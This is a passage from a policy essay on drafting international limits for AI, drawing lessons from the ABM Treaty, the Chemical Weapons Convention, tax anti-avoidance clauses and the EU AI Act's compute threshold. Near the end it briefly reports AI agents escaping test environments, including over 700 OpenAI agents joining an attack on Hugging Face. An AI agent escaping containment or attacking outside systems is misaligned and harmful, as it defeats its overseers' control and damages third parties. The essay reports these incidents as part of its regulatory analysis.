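The United States also made an accusation that rested on an open term. It claimed that Soviet activities, taken together, suggested that the country might be preparing a nationwide defence. No single photograph could prove or disprove this. The United States was still making the accusation in 1990, after the Soviet Union had admitted the radar violation.

### "Tested in an ABM mode"

The open terms caused a different kind of argument. *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000) describes most American complaints in the treaty's first fifteen years as falling into grey areas, which the two governments cleared up by writing agreed statements.

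In one case, the Americans suspected that the Soviets were testing air-defence radars against strategic missiles at a missile-defence test range in Kazakhstan. They complained in the Standing Consultative Commission, the Soviet Union soon stopped, and in 1978 the two sides defined the disputed phrase, "tested in an ABM mode". Under the commission's *Agreed Statement Regarding Certain Provisions of Articles II, IV, and VI*, a radar had been tested in this way if, for example, it had tracked a strategic missile and guided an interceptor towards it, whether or not the interceptor hit. The statement exempted early-warning radars, space-tracking radars and radars that only took measurements during tests. The two governments would take any new ambiguity over a radar back to the commission and resolve it on a "mutually acceptable basis".

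A court turns a standard into a rule in the same way, except that here both parties had to consent. The process worked reasonably well. In 1990, the American government acknowledged that it knew of no violations of the 1978 definition. The two sides kept working on such details even while quarrelling over Krasnoyarsk. The Standing Consultative Commission's *Common Understanding* (1985) developed the part of the statement on running air-defence and missile-defence tests at the same range.

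The United States also made a rule for its own reviewers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000), a test of another kind of defence needed further review if the target flew faster than 2 kilometres per second or the interception took place above 40 kilometres. Crossing either threshold meant that officials had to compare the test with the 1978 definition, not that the test was illegal. Nobody running a weapons programme could therefore skip the comparison. A government that judges itself can make its verdicts more reliable in this way, although its rival still has to take them on trust.

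### The treaty reinterpreted

In 1983, President Reagan announced a programme to defend the whole country against missiles, possibly with lasers in space. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned developing, testing or deploying missile defences in space. It defined such a defence as a system to counter strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars.

In October 1985, the Reagan administration declared that this definition covered only the technology of 1972. Under this reading, the United States could develop and test lasers in space and would need to consult the Soviet Union only before deploying them. The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, argued that the text was ambiguous and that Soviet negotiators had refused to limit future technology.

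Almost all of the treaty's other American negotiators rejected this. They pointed out that the word "currently" meant the list only gave examples, and that in 1971 a Soviet negotiator had agreed that the ban covered any present or future components. The head of the Soviet general staff had published the same reading in June 1985, before the Americans changed theirs.

The commission could not settle this dispute, because the United States, one of its two members, had adopted the new reading. Congress and the Soviet Union stopped the United States from acting on it. The Senate had approved the treaty after officials explained it in the older sense, and in 1987 Congress barred spending on tests that went beyond that reading. Until 1989, the Soviet Union also refused to sign an agreement on cutting strategic weapons unless the United States kept to the older reading. The administration still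 claimed the new reading was correct but kept its tests within the old one.

Papić defends open terms partly because arguing over them can bring out the values behind a rule, and this argument did make both governments spell out what they thought the ban was for. But the United States legislature could read the negotiating record and withhold money, while Katayev could only write his doubts in an internal note. Two states that judge themselves under the same standard may therefore face very different checks at home, and the state with weaker checks will find it easier to decide doubtful cases in its own favor.

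### Numbers in 1997

By the 1990s, the United States wanted better defences against regional missiles, such as the Scuds that Iraq had fired in the 1991 Gulf War. The treaty allowed these defences unless they could counter strategic missiles, but the difference between regional and strategic missiles had become unclear. In 1972, the two sides had treated a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometres as strategic. China now had a regional missile with a range of 3,500 kilometres, so a defence against it might be illegal by the 1972 benchmark.

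Talks began in late 1993. The United States proposed that the treaty cover a defence only if it had demonstrated that it could destroy a target flying faster than 5 kilometres per second. Russia wanted a limit of 3 kilometres per second for both the target and the interceptor, and it wanted to count what a system could do as well as what tests had shown. The American army's main new interceptor flew at about 2.8 kilometres per second, but two options for the navy flew at 4 or more.

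The two sides signed a compromise in September 1997:

| | Interceptors up to 3 km per second | Faster interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed of target in tests** | At most 5 km per second | At most 5 km per second |
| **Range of target in tests** | At most 3,500 km | At most 3,500 km |
| **Based in space** | Not covered (treated as faster) | Forbidden |
| **Who decides whether the system is legal** | Nobody needs to, if the tests stay within the limits | Each government, for its own systems |

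This is roughly what Bodansky's account predicts. The United States was building the new defences and wanted to decide for itself whether the more powerful ones were allowed. Russia was mostly watching and asked for more numerical limits. But the American government also proposed a lax rule, and got one for its slower interceptors, which it could then build without a legal argument.

The self-judged part remained contentious. The agreement provided for consultations about faster systems, and the Clinton administration insisted that this gave Russia no veto. Some Russian observers thought both countries had to agree before the United States could deploy such a system. Some members of Congress expected their own government to hold back anyway to avoid long disputes. The agreements never took effect, and the United States left the treaty in 2002. Like most arms control agreements, the treaty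 let a state withdraw if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. Abbott and colleagues point out that the withdrawing state also decides whether that has happened.

### What a joint commission can settle

According to *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, an account of the treaty, the American government believed in 1982 that every Soviet activity it had questioned in the commission had either stopped or been acceptably explained. It discovered the Krasnoyarsk radar a year later. In one earlier case, the United States thought the Soviets were digging forbidden missile silos. The Soviets explained that the holes were for command centres and eventually laid out the parts where American satellites could see them.

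The commission did well when the accused government could clear itself by revealing facts or could stop what it was doing without losing much. It could also define technical terms. It failed over Krasnoyarsk, where the Soviet Union would have had to give up an expensive radar and admit a breach. Even the 1997 compromise on faster interceptors depended on a meeting between Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin, after officials had been deadlocked for more than a year.

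Two governments drafting a red line should therefore not rely on a joint commission to rule on the most serious cases. A commission can still be worth having, because it can clear up misunderstandings before they become serious.

### AI companies as their own judges

AI companies have set limits on themselves that no other party had to agree to. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

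Anthropic had always judged whether its own safeguards were adequate. The new version of its policy adds another open question for it to judge, whether its lead is significant. The change is understandable, since a company that stops alone may fall behind, much like a state that disarms alone. But Anthropic could rewrite its policy without anyone's consent, which a state cannot do with a treaty.

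OpenAI judged itself more severely but also chose the consequences. Its Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, with "Critical" above "High". In August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (Reuters, August 2026) reported that OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level, and it began releasing the model two days later. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, September 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities.

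The company did not deny that its model had crossed the line, but it decided for itself that restricted access was a sufficient response. A drafter who worries only about who declares a crossing could overlook who chooses the remedy, because a state that honestly reports its own violation may still choose a mild one.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*, September 2026). Evaluators with good access could make a lenient verdict easier to notice, even if they had no power to overrule it.

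### The cost of letting each state judge itself

Suppose the two states in the invented example forbid seriously dangerous AI projects and let each state judge its own projects. Neither stops a harmless project, but each persuades itself that half of its dangerous projects are safe enough. Five of the ten dangerous projects then go ahead each year, causing a loss of 5 × 20 = 100 units, half the loss with no limit.

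The middle line costs 52 units if nobody evades it, plus 20 for each dangerous project that slips below it unchanged.

| Who decides, and by what test | Dangerous projects missed | Harmless projects stopped | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral panel, standard | 1 | 9 | 29 |
| Middle line, no project slips under | 2 | 12 | 52 |
| Middle line, two slip under | 4 | 12 | 92 |
| Each state judges itself, standard | 5 | 0 | 100 |
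| Middle line, three slip under | 5 | 12 | 112 |

The line is better for the two states than the self-judged standard only if no more than two projects are redesigned to fall under it. If four are, as in the earlier calculation that gave 132 units, the states would be better off judging themselves. A project that a state runs above the line and hides also adds 20 units, so hidden and redesigned projects both count toward the limit of two.

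The comparison depends on how lenient the states are. If they clear only four dangerous projects, the standard leads to a loss of 80 units, and the line does better only if no more than one project slips under it. If they clear seven, the loss is 140, and the line does better as long as no more than four slip under. A drafter therefore has to guess whether these governments are better at justifying dangerous projects under a standard or at redesigning them to stay under a line.

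Counting the cost of disputes would favour the line. If the self-judged standard led to one more serious dispute every ten years than the line did, and each dispute cost 200 units, the standard's yearly cost would rise to 120 units. The line would still cost less with three evasions.

The total also doesn't show who bears the loss. Suppose each state has five dangerous projects, and one state stops all of its projects while the other stops none. The total loss is still 100 units, but only the state that kept its promise is in danger. That state would have little reason to keep its promise, and if it restarted its projects, the total loss would rise to 200.

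The two states could judge each other's projects. Neither would be tempted to overlook danger, but either might object to its rival's projects to slow it down. If they objected to every project, the loss would be 90 units, slightly less than if each state judged its own, because a harmless project is worth so little in this example. Real governments would value their own projects more highly and would be unlikely to sign such an agreement.

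A joint commission would be easier to accept. If it talked each state out of clearing one dangerous project a year, the loss under the self-judged standard would fall from 100 units to 60, and the middle line would have a smaller loss only if no dangerous project fell below it.

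## Word the limit so that it covers later technology

Whoever judges a limit may have to apply its wording to technology invented after it was written. Canfil (2026), in *Convergent Flexibility*, argues that how well an imprecise limit survives new technology depends on whether its terms are general or vague.

### Vague terms and general terms

A term is vague if it is unclear what it covers, so that opposite readings are equally plausible. For example, nobody can say exactly how many missiles are "too many". A term is general if it covers a broad category. "Vehicle" is more general than "horse-drawn carriage", because every horse-drawn carriage is a vehicle, but it is not necessarily vaguer.

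Canfil borrows an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, a rule against vehicles in a park. Suppose a park's managers ban horse-drawn carriages in 1885. The wording is clear, and it sensibly lets in parents with baby carriages. A year later the first motor car appears, and the ban doesn't cover it because no horse is pulling it. If the managers had banned vehicles, most people would have agreed that the ban covered cars, even though nobody had seen a car when the managers wrote the ban. If they had banned "unsuitable traffic", motorists and walkers could each have claimed that the wording supported them.

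The difference matters more between states than in a park, because international law generally lets a state do whatever no rule forbids. If a treaty lists particular weapons, a state that invents another one can wait while its rivals try to persuade it to negotiate. The rivals can accuse the inventor of a violation immediately if the treaty bans a general category. Canfil therefore expects states that are behind in a technology to prefer wording that covers new inventions automatically. A state confident of staying ahead may prefer a list.

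General terms have drawbacks too. A ban on vehicles keeps out ambulances and perhaps baby carriages, so the managers have replaced a rule that covers too little with one that covers too much. People may also disagree about whether a child's tricycle is a vehicle. Canfil accepts that readers with different experience can disagree in such cases, but he expects fewer disagreements as a category gets broader.

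A list can also weaken the general term it accompanies. The Reagan administration used the list of 1972 technology in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to argue that the treaty's general definition left out lasers.

### A satellite treaty for 2039

Canfil tested his theory on 450 legal professionals and law students, whom he recruited mainly through national security law societies at five American law schools. They competed for about $25,000 in prizes by writing legal advice on an invented case. The typical participant spent more than two hours on the task and wrote about 600 words.

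The case is set in 2039. All countries have ratified an Orbital Convention that allows each country 1,000 "restricted" satellites and any number of "permitted" ones. One country has developed a new satellite, XNS, and would exceed its limit if XNS counted as restricted. Participants had to classify XNS and defend their answer.

Canfil varied three things, which made eight versions of the case:

- **The satellite.** XNS either followed a repeating path, like earlier satellites, or a path that never quite repeated, around the combined gravity of the Earth, Sun and Moon.
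- **The treaty text.** The specific text defined restricted satellites partly by their orbit around a "planetary barycenter" (a planetary centre of mass). The imprecise text referred to a "gravitational centerpoint".
- **The client.** Participants advised either a neutral registration office or the government that had invented XNS, which called it a top national priority.

He combined each participant's answer with how confident they were, on a seven-point scale. Minus 3 meant that they were sure the treaty permitted XNS and plus 3 that they were sure it restricted XNS. The estimates in Canfil's *Supplementary Material for Convergent Flexibility* imply these average scores for participants who advised the neutral office:

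| | Familiar kind of orbit | New kind of orbit |
|---|---|---|
| **Specific text** | 2.19 | −2.04 |
| **Imprecise text** | 0.56 | 1.14 |

Specific wording was much the better choice for the familiar satellite and much the worse one for the new satellite. The article's main figure, −4.837, measures this reversal. It is not an average score, since no score can be below −3. Specific wording raised the score by 1.63 for the familiar satellite and lowered it by 3.18 for the new one, a difference of 4.81. (The article and its appendix differ slightly.)

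The client made little difference to the scores. Participants who advised the government scored 0.272 points lower than those who advised the neutral office, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But in their reasons, those advising the neutral office relied on the plain meaning of the text, while those advising the government warned that a strained reading would damage the country's credibility.

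The result for specific wording is partly built into the design. Lawyers read a text that mentions only planetary centres as leaving out an orbit around the Earth, Sun and Moon, which it does almost by definition. The experiment is weaker evidence on the more interesting question of whether general wording leads people to agree. In the imprecise version, two of the four provisions that Canfil varied were general and the other two were vague, so no group read a text that was only general or only vague. He defends the mixture as a harder test, since the vague provisions should have made readers disagree.

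They may have done so. On a six-point-wide scale, the scores of participants who read the imprecise text typically differed from the predictions of Canfil's statistical model by about 2.2 points. His figures imply a typical difference of about 1.4 points for the specific text. The imprecise text made people lean towards restricting the new satellite, but it left them more divided than the specific text did.

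The finding about the client is also weaker than it looks, because the data are consistent with no effect but also with one of about 0.6 points. In one of Canfil's models, the government's advisers scored 0.62 points lower when the text was imprecise and the satellite familiar, narrowly missing the usual threshold for statistical significance. A drop that large would bring the average close to zero, where participants lean neither way.

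The participants also differed from real legal advisers. Their median age was 25, and 60% were still students. They knew that a panel including a senior law professor would judge their briefs on clarity, logic and persuasiveness, which gave them a reason to avoid far-fetched arguments. A foreign ministry's lawyer may work for a minister who wants such arguments. About 6% of participants were Chinese citizens, too few to show whether Chinese and American lawyers would read a text in the same way. A government can also ignore good advice, and Canfil acknowledges that agreement on what the law means may not be enough to make a state obey it.

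### Tear gas in Vietnam

The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which has fewer than 350 words, condemns the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and of analogous materials. It does not mention tear gas, which police forces continued to use.

In March 1965, newspapers reported that American and South Vietnamese forces had used tear gas in combat, including new types much stronger than older ones. American officials argued that the gases were more humane than ordinary weapons, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara walked through a cloud of tear gas to show that the effects wore off. Other governments, including close allies, were not persuaded. The protocol's wording made no exception for gases that rarely killed, and critics associated them with the gas attacks of the First World War. President Johnson withdrew the army's authority to use the gases without his approval.

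The United States had never ratified the protocol, and President Nixon wanted to do so before talks on a new chemical weapons treaty. But his officials concluded in 1969 that most governments read the protocol as covering tear gas. Only Australia and Portugal would openly support the American view that it did not. If the United States joined and kept using the gas, others would accuse it of a violation, but joining with a formal exception for tear gas would appear to admit that the protocol forbade the gas. President Ford renounced the use of tear gas in war by executive order in 1975, and the United States ratified the protocol.

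General wording clearly put the Americans at a disadvantage in this argument. If the protocol had listed the gases of the First World War, they could have said that the new ones were not on it. But it took ten years to reach this outcome, and American troops had left Vietnam in 1973, so the concession was much easier to make by then. Ford's order also set national policy, kept exceptions for some defensive uses, and did not concede that earlier use had been illegal. The war's unpopularity probably added to the pressure. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments signed in 1993, addresses this question expressly instead of relying on general wording. It forbids using riot-control agents as a method of warfare and allows police to use them.

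### Novichok and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Canfil uses that convention as his example of failure. It is about 200 pages long, and its schedules list particular chemicals but originally left out the novichoks, a group of Soviet nerve agents. According to Canfil, the Soviet Union kept quiet about them during the negotiations. The United States reportedly knew of them from 1990 but did not mention them for fear of exposing its intelligence sources. In March 2018, somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a novichok in Salisbury, England. Canfil claims that other states could not accuse Russia of a violation because the convention did not list the agent.

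The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as one unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, industry or protection against chemical weapons, and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, describes the convention's lists of chemicals as a way of implementing this general ban, not as its limits.

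Britain did accuse Russia. On 13 March 2018, nine days after the attack, it told the governing council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention, that Russia was "highly likely" to be "implicated in chemical weapons use" and that it had failed for years to declare its development programmes. Russia called the accusation unfounded, so Canfil is also wrong to say that everyone agreed Russia was behind the attack.

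He also misstates the casualties, writing that Skripal, his daughter and four other people died. The Skripals survived, and the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* calls the attack an attempted assassination. ITV News' *Novichok added to banned list of chemical weapons after Salisbury poisoning* (2019) reports the death of Dawn Sturgess, a victim of a later poisoning with the same agent in nearby Amesbury. Her partner, Charlie Rowley, and a police officer, Nick Bailey, survived.

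As Canfil says, the OPCW did not find Russia in breach, but the chemical's absence from the convention's list does not explain this. Britain chose not to start the convention's formal clarification procedure, and Russia sat on the council that would have handled it. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed which chemical the attackers had used but could not determine who had used it, which was what Britain and Russia disagreed about.

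The lists matter because states have to declare the facilities that work with the most dangerous listed chemicals and let inspectors in. OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) applies these duties to the novichoks only from 7 June 2020, when the expanded list took effect. Before then, a state could make a small quantity without declaring it and, if discovered, claim that it was studying protective equipment. The general ban is much harder to apply to a laboratory closed to inspectors than to a poisoning, which nobody could describe as research.

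With these corrections, the case fits Canfil's theory better than his own account of it does. The list went out of date, as he predicts, but the general ban covered a chemical that its drafters had not listed, and Russia denied the attack instead of arguing that the agent was legal.

Updating the list was slow and did not solve the problem for long. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two broad families of chemicals, which covered at least 300 billion possible structures. Russia objected that some of these might not be very toxic, and proposed a version of the same two families that covered seven chemicals. In November 2019 the member states accepted both the Western proposal and a modified Russian one. In August 2020, two months after the new list took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with another unlisted agent, which combined features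 of several that had just been added.

A list of dangerous things can also teach people how to make them. Kelle reports that governments often raised this concern during the talks, and that the OPCW's scientific advisers could not verify the published structures of the novichoks. States that knew more about them had reason not to share it. Two governments that wanted to ban a dangerous way of training AI would have the same problem, because naming the method would tell others that it works.

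### How a compute line ages

A limit on training compute can go out of date even if nobody invents anything dramatic, because developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts this gain at about three times a year. If a capability needs *C* operations today and efficiency improves *r* times a year, then after *t* years it needs:

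*C* ÷ *r*<sup>*t*</sup>

The requirement therefore falls tenfold in log 10 ÷ log *r* years. If it falls threefold each year, a capability that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will need 10<sup>25</sup> after about 2.1 years.

The rate may be higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models that had taken different tests on a common scale. Their estimates of efficiency gains were higher than earlier ones, though broadly consistent with them. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the requirement falls tenfold in 1.3 years. Developers also improve models after the main training run, for example by training them further on particular skills. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that this adds another threefold gain each year. Two threefold gains would multiply to ninefold a year, and the requirement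 would fall tenfold in just over a year.

| Years from now | At 3 times a year | At 6 times a year | At 9 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> |

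These rates are averages across many models and may not hold for a particular dangerous skill. But even the slowest would make a fixed line far too high within a few years. The expanded list of chemicals took effect 27 months after the Salisbury attack. Over the same period, a compute line that was right at the start would become about 12 times too high at a rate of three times a year, and nearly 60 times too high at six times a year.

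Careful wording can slow this down a little. If an agreement counts only the operations in the main training run, a state can stay below the limit by doing more of the work afterwards. Counting all computation used to create or improve a model would prevent this. The broader wording is no vaguer, although inspectors would have more to measure. It would still not help with better algorithms, which reduce the number of operations needed.

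Developers are also using more compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold to fivefold a year, so a state whose largest project is a tenth of the permitted size could reach the line in about a year and a half. Whether the line should move down or up depends on what makes a project dangerous. If the danger is that a model could help somebody make a pathogen, the line has to move down as it takes less compute to train a model that can do so. If the danger is that one state's model could overwhelm the other's computer defences, the right line depends on how good those defences are. Once they improve, both states may be safe with much larger models, and a fixed line will stop more and more harmless projects.

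Suppose the danger in the invented example is the kind that takes less computing power over time. At the start, the middle line stops eight dangerous projects and 12 harmless ones. Each year, better algorithms let two more of those dangerous projects and three more of the harmless ones fit below it.

| Years since the governments set the line | Dangerous projects missed | Harmless projects stopped | Yearly cost |
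|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 12 | 52 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 89 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 126 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 163 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 200 |

After four years the line stops nothing, even though nobody has evaded it on purpose, and the cost is the same as having no limit. The average cost is 70.5 units a year if the governments reset the line every two years, and 89 if they reset it every three years, which is about the same as banning all 100 projects (90 units).

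The decline would be slower if the two states used better algorithms to build more capable models instead of smaller ones, since those projects would stay above the line. But a state that wants to run a forbidden project has an incentive to build a smaller model that falls below the line.

### Who can block an update

The European Union can change the compute threshold in its AI law on its own, but two governments that share a limit need each other's consent to change it. As a compute limit gets easier to stay below, the state with the better algorithms gains most by refusing to update it, and that state will often have the most dangerous projects.

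The Chemical Weapons Convention has a procedure for such refusals. When the OPCW's 41-member council recommends a change to the lists, the change takes effect unless a member state objects within 90 days. According to the Arms Control Association, an objection leads to a vote by all the parties. Russia objected to the Western proposal in April 2019, which delayed it until the yearly conference in November. But Russia could not expect to block the proposal for ever, and it withdrew its objection once the other states accepted Russia's own modified proposal.

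Two governments cannot copy this, because neither can outvote the other. They can still choose what happens if they fail to agree.

| How the line changes | What happens if the two governments do not agree | Who can block a change |
|---|---|---|
| Both sign a new number | The old number stays | Either government |
| The agreement expires on a set date | There is no limit | Either, and a refusal to renew also ends the limit |
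| A formula lowers the line every year | The line keeps falling | Neither, unless the agreement lets a government withdraw |
| A neutral technical body sets the number | The body's number applies | Neither, but they must first agree on the body |
| The limit has no number and uses a general term | The term covers new projects | Neither, but each can dispute what the term covers |

An expiry date gives the most power to whichever government cares least about the limit, even though it seems to force them all to review it. If a formula lowers the line automatically, the more cautious government has the advantage, because its rival has to offer something to stop the line from falling.

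A formula can misjudge how fast efficiency will improve. If the line falls threefold a year but efficiency improves sixfold, the line will be twice as high as it should be after one year and eight times as high after three. If efficiency improves more slowly than expected, the line will start to block harmless projects. The governments could reduce the error by agreeing on a set of tests and adjusting the line every year to the compute that the most efficient known model needed to pass them. But they would have to share those results, and each government would have a reason to hide its best algorithms so that the line fell more slowly.

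They could also set the first line lower than they currently need. If they expect to revise it every two years and efficiency improves threefold a year, a line meant to catch a capability that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today should start at about 10<sup>25</sup>. It would stop some harmless projects at first, but would become more accurate until the next revision. A government that dislikes the low number would have a reason to join the talks, whereas under a high number it could wait.

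## Combine a fixed line with an open-ended test

Even if governments update a line every two years, a state can redesign a project between updates so that it falls just under the current number. Tax authorities have long dealt with this kind of evasion, and they rarely rely on numbers alone.

### A rule with a backstop clause

In 1928, Evelyn Gregory wanted to sell 1,000 shares that belonged to a company she owned. If the company had handed them to her, she would have owed tax on a dividend. American law let shareholders receive shares untaxed in a corporate reorganisation, so she set up a new company, had the shares moved into it and dissolved it six days after creating it. She then sold the shares and declared only a capital gain, which the law taxed less heavily. Every step fitted the wording of the statute. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the US Supreme Court ruled against her anyway,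 because the new company had never done any business and existed only to pass on the shares.

The Court had in effect added a backstop clause, an open-ended test that catches conduct which evades a rule's wording. Many countries have since written such clauses into their tax codes as general anti-avoidance rules. In 2010, Congress put the American judges' version into statute. A transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose besides saving that tax. A taxpayer whose transaction fails the test owes the tax plus a penalty of 20%, or 40% if the return did not disclose the relevant facts.

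The law professor David Weisbach made the main economic argument for these clauses in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). Kaplow advised writing rules for common conduct and leaving rare conduct to standards, but Weisbach pointed out that rare conduct becomes common if a rule undertaxes it. Suppose a rule taxes 98 kinds of sale correctly and undertaxes two odd kinds that almost nobody uses. Once advisers notice, people will switch to those two. Lawmakers then have to add more rules, which have gaps of their own, and the code grows. A backstop clause removes the benefit of switching, so lawmakers can keep the simple rule and tolerate its mistakes. On this argument, a rule with an open-ended test attached can be simpler than a rule without one.

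Levmore, replying at the same symposium in *Double Blind Lawmaking and Other Comments on Formalism in the Tax Law*, drew attention to Weisbach's point that anti-abuse rules work in only one direction. The tax office can use such a rule against a taxpayer who pays too little under the wording of the law, but a taxpayer who pays too much under that wording cannot use the rule to pay less. A backstop therefore reduces under-inclusion but not over-inclusion. In the invented AI example, it could catch dangerous projects below the middle line but would not exempt the 12 harmless projects above it.

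The clause brings back some of the uncertainty that the rule removed, though most people never notice. An employee with an ordinary salary has no reason to worry about economic substance. The uncertainty affects people who plan around the rules, many of whom would otherwise exploit them. But it also affects some honest taxpayers with unusual finances, who may give up a legitimate arrangement or pay for expensive advice.

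Britain tried to limit this problem when it adopted a general anti-abuse rule in 2013. The rule covers an arrangement only if entering into it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". This protects taxpayers whose conduct reasonable people could disagree about. The tax office must ask an independent advisory panel for an opinion before it uses the rule. It does not have to follow the opinion, but a court must take it into account.

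Adjudicators may still use a backstop too little or inconsistently. *Textualism Without Tax Shelters* (Nielsen, 2021) says that American judges who decide cases by the ordinary meaning of the text have increasingly rejected or narrowed anti-abuse doctrines, because they worry that these doctrines stop taxpayers from relying on the law as written. Critics say these judges legitimise abusive tax shelters.

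Choi, in *The substantive canons of tax law*, blames part of the trouble on how courts have framed the tests. Courts traditionally weigh many facts about the taxpayer's case but ignore the particular statute at issue. Some judges consider the statute anyway, so similar cases come out differently. Ignoring the statute is a problem because governments sometimes want people to do things for tax reasons. If Congress offers a tax credit to make unprofitable wind farms worth building, a test that requires a purpose besides tax could disqualify the projects Congress wanted. Choi would treat the anti-abuse doctrines as presumptions that the text or purpose of the statute at issue can rebut.

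Two governments could borrow this idea by writing down what their line is meant to stop, so that whoever applies the backstop can compare a project with that purpose. The test should probably not depend on motive. A tax court can read a company's emails to find out why it did something, but a rival government usually cannot, and governments applying the Chemical Weapons Convention's general ban have the same difficulty. It is easier to judge whether a project below the line could do substantially the same harm as those above it.

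### A presumption that evidence can overturn

The European Union's AI Act places special duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly a risk of large-scale harm. They must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act uses a standard to define these models, which is that they have "high-impact capabilities". But it presumes that a model has such capabilities if the developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations of training compute.

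The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the Act's explanation that developers allocate computing resources before training starts, so they can often know early that a model will cross the line. A provider can then contest the classification by arguing that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, or that it has them but still poses no systemic risk, according to Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act Obligations on General Purpose AI Model Providers*. Technology's Legal Edge reports that the Commission's July 2025 guidelines require the provider to base its case on the model's capabilities.

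The Commission can also designate a model below the line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The Act lists criteria such as the model's performance on benchmarks and its number of users. The Commission has indicated that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that power AI agents, though it calls its views on agents preliminary.

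Unlike a tax backstop, this arrangement can correct errors in both directions. The compute figure determines who must produce the evidence. If a model is above the line, the provider must show that it is safe enough to be exempt from the duties. The Commission must show that a model below the line is not safe enough for that exemption.

In the invented example, clearing all 12 harmless projects above the middle line would save 12 units a year, but clearing one dangerous project by mistake would lose 20. A drafter with those numbers should care much more about the correction that reaches dangerous projects below the line than the one that releases harmless projects above it. Mistakes in the EU do less harm than in the example because crossing the line brings duties rather than a ban.

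Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Amendments that took effect a few days earlier postponed other parts of the Act, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that they did not suspend the duties on general-purpose models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can request documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and impose fines. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) adds that the Commission can restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A provider can be fined just for refusing a request for information.

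The AI Office sent its first formal requests later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes that providers with systemic-risk models received additional questions.

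On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped their test environments. In one case, more than 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the Commission's executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, and that the Commission always starts with requests for information but could open formal investigations.

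These steps test the duties that follow from the classification more than the classification itself. The presumption would get a real test only if a provider contested it, or if the Commission designated a smaller model and defended its decision.

Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably cross it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. A presumption works best when most models above the line are risky and only a few providers have good grounds to contest it. If dozens of ordinary models cross the line, either the Commission has to judge many contests or many providers have to take on unnecessary duties.

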